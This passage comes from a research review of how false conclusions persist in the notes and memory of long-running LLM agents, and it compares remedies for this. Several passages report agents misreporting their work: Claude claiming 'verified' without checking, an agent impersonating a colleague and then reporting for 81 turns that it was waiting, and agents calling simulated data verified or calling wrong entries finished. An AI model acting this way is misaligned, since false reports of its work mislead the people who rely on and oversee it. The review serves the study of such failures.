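Claude's own checks were little help. It sometimes said "verified" when it had not checked, and some of its verification documents contained coefficients that were not in the paper. A false "verified" in a note is worse than no entry, because a later session will take it as a record of a test. Comparing the draft with the detailed files for each task was more useful and often revealed formulas that did not match Claude's notes. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but in a few cases all of them had missed the same terms.

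The project still took two weeks instead of the usual year, and Schwartz considers the final paper a valuable contribution. Working from summaries helped make this possible, because Claude did better with results it could look up than with those it had to keep in context.

The events of a story, unlike a physics formula, cannot be derived again once they are lost. EshAlora (2026), in *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?*, describes a thriller played out with Claude over more than 6,000 messages. After a compaction in September, Claude Opus 5.5 had lost some recent events and guessed wrongly about one of them. The saved transcript went back only as far as the compaction, and when the model tried to read the chat's history, it reported a message that a safety filter had flagged the chat. The user retold the events, and the model wrote them down. This is a minor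 case from a single user, but it shows that a saved transcript helps only if the agent can open it.

### Where errors enter in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The runs came from two public collections and mostly involved answering research questions. One instance of Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest error that led to the failure.

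An example from outside the 95 runs illustrates the behaviour under study. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence that something was wrong, but it never acted on them, and the run ended with the task unfinished.

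In the 95 runs, errors began early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through. The median gap between that point and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run's length. In 71 runs, the error first affected the agents' picture of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts, or a belief about what a web page had shown. About 42 percent of the errors were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26 percent were things an agent made up, such as a lookup that never took place, and 11 percent were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

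In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For instance, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

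That last finding comes only from failed runs. In each one, Wang and colleagues traced an error that had carried through to the failure. If the agents had corrected that error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The agents did repair other errors in some of the runs. The study therefore describes what uncorrected errors look like, but it can't show what share of errors agents correct.

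Most of these runs were also short, with a median of 33 steps in one of the two main systems and nine in the other. Many agents ignored evidence that was still in their context, so context loss cannot explain why they ignored it. This makes the runs a useful baseline for cases where the context has been summarised. An agent that overlooks contrary evidence may notice it later, unless compaction has removed it by then.

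The labels are uncertain because no human annotator repeated the work. In 52 of 88 runs, the starting point Claude labelled was within one step of the step that humans had marked as decisive, although the two labels have slightly different meanings. The collections also have faults. One of them includes 58 failures from the system Magentic-One. In 25 of these, a content filter stopped the run, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

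### What developers advise

Developers' public advice on notes addresses several of these failures. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), an Anthropic guide, recommends a progress file that lists completed tasks, known limitations, measured accuracy, and failed approaches and why they failed. The guide's sample entry records that a method for solving a system of equations failed because the system was "too stiff", and names the method that replaced it. Because the note includes the reason, a later session can reconsider the rejected method if the equations change.

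Mishra-Sharma also wants the agent to be able to check its work against something other than its notes. In the main example, Claude Opus 4.6 spent several days rebuilding a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang, comparing its results with those of an established program throughout. The results came to agree within one percent across the program's outputs. For a while, however, the agent tested only one set of input values, so a note in a progress file saying "tests pass" would have covered much less than a reader might assume.

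The guide treats an agent's claim to have finished as provisional. It suggests a loop that sends the agent back to work and asks whether it is really done, up to 20 times in the example. Mishra-Sharma says this works because the agent will then acknowledge that the work falls short. The check takes little effort, but it relies on the agent's own judgement, which Schwartz found unreliable when Claude was under pressure to agree. The target in the guide's example is a measured accuracy of 0.1 percent, so the agent can check its work against a measurement instead of relying only on its own opinion.

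With good tests, work can continue across many sessions. The guide mentions an Anthropic project in which Claude spent roughly 2,000 sessions building a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and the memory store, then revises the store. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review each change before it takes effect. In the Heifer case, a reviewer could have checked the proposed "social proof" against the charity's email before the agents repeated it.

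## Tests of remedies

Developers can address a false conclusion when the system writes it down, while it is stored, when it passes to a new context, or after it causes a failure. Earlier remedies can use more of the source, but they have to treat every conclusion alike because nobody yet knows which ones will matter.

### Checking claims at writing

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) puts a filter between the model that extracts facts and the store that keeps them. A language model rates how strongly the source text supports a proposed fact, from 0 to 1. It does this five times, and the filter saves the fact only if the average is at least 0.7. If the text says that Alice graduated in 2012, a proposed fact that she graduated in 2015 should fail. A filter based on relevance or novelty would have no basis for choosing between the two years.

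To test the filter, Zhang and Li took true statements from two collections of long conversations and made a false copy of each by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. Half of the proposed facts were therefore false. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Conversations and model | True facts saved | False facts saved |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-32B | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
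| LoCoMo, Llama 3.3 70B | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Multi-Session Chat, Qwen2.5-32B | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |
| Multi-Session Chat, Llama 3.3 70B | 38 of 41 | 18 of 41 |

With Qwen, the filter reduced the false share of saved facts from 50 percent to 34 and 37 percent in the two collections. However, it let through more than half of the false facts in the second collection and threw away 42 percent of the true facts in the first. The filter's prompt demands explicit support, but people had often only implied these true facts or spread them over several messages.

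The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because Zhang and Li had already placed the true version of each fact in the store from which the filter took its supporting text. A real store might contain no true version, or several copies of the false one. In the simulations with invented company figures, a rule that saved only answers agreeing with the existing records strengthened a false majority.

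On short synthetic texts, 1.2 percent of the saved facts were false, which Zhang and Li regard as an upper limit on performance. On those texts, one reading did almost as well as five and took about 75 milliseconds per fact instead of 340. Zhang and Li did not compare one reading with five on the real conversations, so it is unclear whether repeated reading helps there.

The filter, like a faithful summary, would preserve a claim that a coding agent wrote down without checking, such as "`round_price` is the cause". Catching that mistake requires a new test or a second source, such as the staff directory in Kwon's access experiment.

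### Separating the worker from the reviewer

An agent that draws lessons from its own work can save a mistaken conclusion as advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. When the payment fails, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps and saves a lesson to reorder them and try again.

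In the method called execute, distil and verify, two agents running on different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's attempts. A third model compares the four records and drafts lessons. The two agents then separately review each draft against all the evidence, and the draft is discarded if either agent rejects it.

Annotators examined lessons from online-shop tasks where at least one attempt had failed, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They found that 5 percent of the lessons from this method endorsed an error the agent had made. The figure was 11 percent for the best rival, which compared four attempts by one model, and 22 percent when an agent reflected on a single attempt.

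Zhu and colleagues also tested the review step on its own, using a fixed set of drafts of which 80 percent were correct. One reviewer rejected 60 percent of the wrong drafts and the other rejected 68 percent. At least one of them rejected 88 percent, close to the roughly 87 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. This is encouraging, because when Asadolahi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade another model's answers, the two models' mistakes tended to coincide. Zhu's reviewers may have done better because they could compare four attempts. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many drafts the set contained, so the close match could be luck.

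Requiring both approvals also discarded 18 percent of the correct drafts. Building the memory used 85 percent more tokens than reflecting on single attempts, but an agent with the finished lessons used 21 percent fewer tokens per task than one without memory.

On new customer-service tasks, an agent with these lessons succeeded 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 81.1 percent for the best rival and 76.4 percent without memory. Most of the gain seems to come from comparing several attempts rather than from reviewing the lessons. On online-shop tasks that the agents had already attempted, the success rate was 82.2 percent without memory, 87.1 percent with unreviewed lessons and 88.6 percent with reviewed ones.

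Zhu and colleagues also measured how much harm a wrong lesson does. They selected new tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson that annotators had confirmed was wrong, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions.

| The wrong lesson | Agent repeats the error | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Correcting an error helped more than deleting it, because the model often made the same error on its own. Remedies that only delete, such as Min and Chen's pruning of unsupported entries, may miss some of the benefit.

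### Storing several explanations

Both of these methods leave an unqualified statement in the store. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. An agent calls an online service, API X, gets several timeouts, and saves the conclusion "API X failed". The timeouts could mean that the service is broken, or only that it is limiting how often the agent can call it.

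In later sessions, the agent reads the entry and avoids API X. The agent would have to call the API to discover that the service works, so the entry goes uncorrected. The agent may also derive a broader lesson from the entry, such as "avoid API X". Replacing the entry with "API X is operational" would help only until the next timeout reversed it.

Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with a score between 0 and 1, and shows the agent all of them. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation with score p, the new score is

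1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence for a rival explanation cuts the score to 0.25.

If "API X is broken" starts at 0.7 and two more timeouts each support it with a strength of 0.7, its score rises to 0.91 and then to 0.97. A successful call then lowers it to 0.25. The formula counts each timeout as separate evidence, although one busy minute could have caused all three. The score also falls to 0.25 whether it rested on two observations or twenty. Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated, so an agent could not safely use 0.97 to decide whether a check is worth making. The system shows the agent that there may be a reason to call API X again, but never makes it do so.

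On LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, BeliefMem's answers scored 42.4 for word overlap with the correct ones. Mem0 scored 35.2, or 41.0 according to its own published figures. On household tasks in ALFWorld, agents succeeded 59.9 percent of the time with BeliefMem, 54.0 percent with the next best system, and 22.4 percent without memory. Hiding the scores from the agent lowered success to 51.8 percent, and keeping only the top explanation lowered it to 28.7 percent.

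These last comparisons probably exaggerate the value of storing alternative explanations. On LoCoMo, the version of BeliefMem that kept only the top explanation scored 22.6, far below Mem0. Mem0 also stores single conclusions, so something besides the missing alternatives must have lowered BeliefMem's score.

Neither benchmark reproduced the API X example. In ALFWorld, Liao and colleagues filled the memory from expert demonstrations before the agent started, so the agent's own false beliefs could not keep it from gathering evidence. A separate test came closer, using 102 wrong entries that ranked high in the search results while the right conclusion did not appear at all. The researchers then updated each entry ten times, drawing at random from valid and misleading observations. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory that stored single conclusions.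 But the researchers supplied the contrary evidence, which an agent that avoids API X would not get.

### When belief updating helps

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested a similar system that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with Bayes' rule. On 385 questions about three LoCoMo conversations, the updating made no useful difference. A judge model accepted 70 percent of answers with Bayesian updating and 72 percent when the system kept only the newest value. People in these conversations rarely contradict themselves, and the system gave every statement the same reliability.

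Singh then had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, and wrote 60 scenarios in which some statements were false. In the four realistic kinds of scenario, belief updating found the current value every time. Keeping the newest value succeeded 67 percent of the time, and a language model that read all the statements succeeded 90 percent of the time. The advantage of belief updating came entirely from scenarios in which false statements were worded tentatively. In a fifth kind of scenario, the true value was worded tentatively and the false one confidently. Belief updating failed every time there, while keeping the newest value succeeded 42 percent of the time. The test therefore shows how much belief updating helps when confident wording is a sign of reliability, but not how often that is true of what people say.

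Confident wording is also easy to fake. A false message that began with "Confirmed" and ended with "verified" received a reliability score of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability at the trust assigned to its channel. In a simulation of this method, 50 false statements from a channel with a trust of 0.2 never displaced a value that four trusted statements supported. Every other method tested failed against the same false statements.

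If a fact has two possible values, a statement with reliability 0.2 multiplies the odds of what it asserts by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so each repetition makes the claim less believable. This protects against repeated false claims, but it also makes true corrections from the same channel less believable. When true corrections came through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. The protection also failed completely when the attacker sent the false claim through a trusted tool, unless the system traced the claim back to its original channel. Singh simulated that tracing but did not build it.

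### Bringing the evidence back at handoff

Zheng and colleagues' system, described earlier, links the agent's facts, hypotheses and tasks to an archive of old outputs. In the same 150 software repairs, they varied which of these outputs the system showed the agent again.

| Old outputs shown to the agent | Repairs solved | Tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent | 80.9% | 169,000 |
| Those with similar wording | 83.3% | 183,000 |
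| Those linked to current facts and unfinished tasks | 80.0% | 210,000 |
| The same, plus evidence for finished tasks after a failure | 86.9% | 209,000 |

Links to current work did no better than showing the latest outputs. The improvement came from reopening finished work when a test failed or the agent withdrew a fact.

During one repair to the mathematics software SymPy, a new failure at step 71 contradicted something the agent believed. The system retrieved outputs from six linked steps, the oldest from 62 steps earlier. The agent then dropped the old belief, recorded a different root cause, rejected its earlier approach and solved the task. Zheng and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but the system often recovered old evidence. The old outputs it retrieved were about 18 steps old on average.

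This remedy unusually used fewer tokens than the alternatives, 43 percent fewer than the most successful competing system and 88 percent fewer than an agent with its full history, which solved only 68 percent of the repairs. Its effectiveness may depend on the model, though. MiniMax's model solved 111 repairs with the remedy and 113 with the competing system, partly because the model often wrote invalid updates to its list of facts and tasks.

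The method also works only when a wrong conclusion causes a visible failure. A failing test can prompt a second look at the diagnosis about `round_price`, but a false note that a customer agreed to new terms may never cause an error message.

### Checking a summary against the next steps

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the summary before it replaces the agent's history. The agent keeps working with its full history while a model writes the summary, and usually completes two to four more steps in that time. A judge model then compares the summary with those steps, looking for facts the agent used that the summary lacks and for differences between the summary's plan and the one the agent followed. If the judge finds a problem, the system repairs the summary before using it.

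In one search, an agent had partly verified one candidate, Tom, and still had to check Declan and Brian. An ordinary summary listed only Declan and Brian, and the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer. With its full history, the agent would have continued with Tom, and the judge could have noticed that his name was missing. About 90 percent of the failures that Chen and colleagues traced to summaries involved similar omissions.

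The tests covered two open-weight models, each with three limits on context length. Compared with ordinary compaction, the check raised success rates by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp. It also cut running time by 11 to 40 percent, because the agent no longer waited for summaries. When the agent kept working but no judge checked the summary, the time savings remained but the gain in success rates disappeared. A judge with 2 or 3 billion parameters worked nearly as well as one with 9 billion.

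The judge rejected 5 to 9 percent of the summaries in coding tasks. If each summary has a 7 percent chance of rejection, about half of the tasks in which an agent compacts its history ten times will include at least one rejected summary. The coding agents compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below usual limits, so systems that summarise less often may gain less.

In coding tasks, about 12 percent of the errors that Chen and colleagues could observe affected the agent only after the check had finished. A more basic limit is that the judge compares the summary with the agent's own behaviour. If the agent has already concluded that `round_price` is the cause, its next steps will assume so, and a summary containing "root cause identified" will pass.

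### Finding the operation that failed

When a memory system gives a wrong answer, the error that caused it may have occurred many sessions earlier. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) modified four memory systems to record the input and output text of each operation, such as extracting, updating or retrieving a fact. To diagnose a failure, an agent starts from the messages that contained the needed information and follows that information forward until an operation loses or distorts it.

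Members of the team identified the faulty operation in 160 failures that had occurred when the systems answered questions about simulated conversations. With GPT-5.4, three methods found the same operation at these rates:

| Method | Faulty operation found | Tokens per failure | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log in one pass | 19% | 1.2 million | 0.9 |
| Follow the information forward | 38% | 1.9 million | 4.1 |
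| Search the operations by keyword | 46% | 0.3 million | 1.0 |

Following the information worked better than keyword search for failures in Mem0, where the fault more often arose when the memory was written. Keyword search worked better when the fault was in retrieval or the final answer.

The diagnoses were useful even though most did not identify the right operation. Deng and colleagues used them to rewrite Mem0's prompts, and its score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent after three rounds. Rewriting the prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7 percent. The reports also showed that Mem0 tended to drop details while keeping general facts, and that its updates sometimes changed a fact's date but not its content. The second fault would undermine any remedy that uses dates to detect stale facts.

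In the main tests, the tracing agent received the correct answer and used it to find the relevant messages. The method therefore suits a developer with a set of test questions better than an agent that cannot otherwise learn that its memory is wrong.

### Why a clean history can mislead

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a known error is removed from an agent's history but its effects remain. The study used 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from one of four versions of the history. The grid always contained the wrong value, and the score was the share of the next few unfinished entries that ended up correct.

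| History given to the continuing agent | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original, including the error | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original, plus a note giving the error, the right value and the grid's current state | 66% |

The rewritten history and the useful note both contained the right value, so access to the answer can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the rewritten history makes the entry look finished, while the note shows that work remains. The note also came as a user message at the end of the history, which may have given it more weight. Many agents also ran out of steps, so an agent could have scored lower just because it was slower.

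In a second experiment, on AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then varied whether the change was present and whether the history reported success or failure. A report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45 to 28 percent when the change was missing, and raised it from 38 to 49 percent when the change was present.

The researchers created the mismatches in AppWorld, but agents produced many of their own on the planning tasks. In 393 of the 1,074 planning tasks that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the history recorded as successfully entered. The safe course for a summariser is to record both the error and what still needs fixing. If a tax table still contains the wrong rate, "tax rate corrected" is a more harmful summary than "tax rate wrong, file not yet changed".

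### Four questions for each remedy

| Remedy | Keeps the source? | Prompts checking? | Preserves uncertainty? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at writing (Zhang and Li) | No | Once, before saving | No | About a third of a second per fact; up to 48% of true facts lost |
| Independent review (Zhu and colleagues) | No | Once, before saving | No | 85% more tokens to build; 18% of correct lessons lost |
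| Several explanations (Liao and colleagues) | References to it | Only by showing alternatives | Yes, uncalibrated | Extra work at each update |
| Reliability and channel trust (Singh) | Supporting text for each update | No | Yes, if the ratings are accurate | Many true corrections from distrusted channels lost |
| Evidence on demand (Zheng and colleagues) | Yes | After a visible failure | Labels hypotheses | 43% fewer tokens than its strongest rival |
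| Check against next steps (Chen and colleagues) | Only until the check ends | Once, before handoff | Only if the next steps reveal it | Extra model calls, but 11–40% less running time |
| Error tracing (Deng and colleagues) | Yes, for the developer | After a known failure | No | 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens per failure |
| Truthful error note (Pakhomov and colleagues) | Keeps the record of the error | Points to unfinished work | No | Someone must first find the error |

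Most of these remedies check the claim themselves and give the working agent no new reason to question it later. Nakayashiki's one-sentence rule about which memories to check could supply that reason with little overhead, provided the agent can still reach the source. An archive like that of Zheng and colleagues would keep the source available, and would also let a system rewrite its notes from the full record, as Liu's better chains did. If the source is short, one of Kwon's source-first notes can hold it without an archive. Kwon's instruction to keep hedges is a simpler way to record uncertainty than a set of scores, and it doesn't imply precision that the system lacks.

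The results for each remedy come only from the people who proposed it. The tests of the filter used planted errors, and belief updating helped in scenarios that Singh wrote. BeliefMem's correction test used wrong entries and observations that the researchers had selected or constructed. Independent review, evidence on demand, the check against next steps and error tracing were tested on mistakes that the systems had made themselves, though on benchmark tasks.

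Tests with planted errors can make a remedy look more useful than it is, because errors are usually far more common in these tests than in real use. In the LoCoMo test with Qwen, the filter saved 58 percent of the true facts and 30 percent of the false ones. At the same rates, if only 50 of 1,000 proposed facts were false, the filter would reject 35 false facts and 399 true ones.
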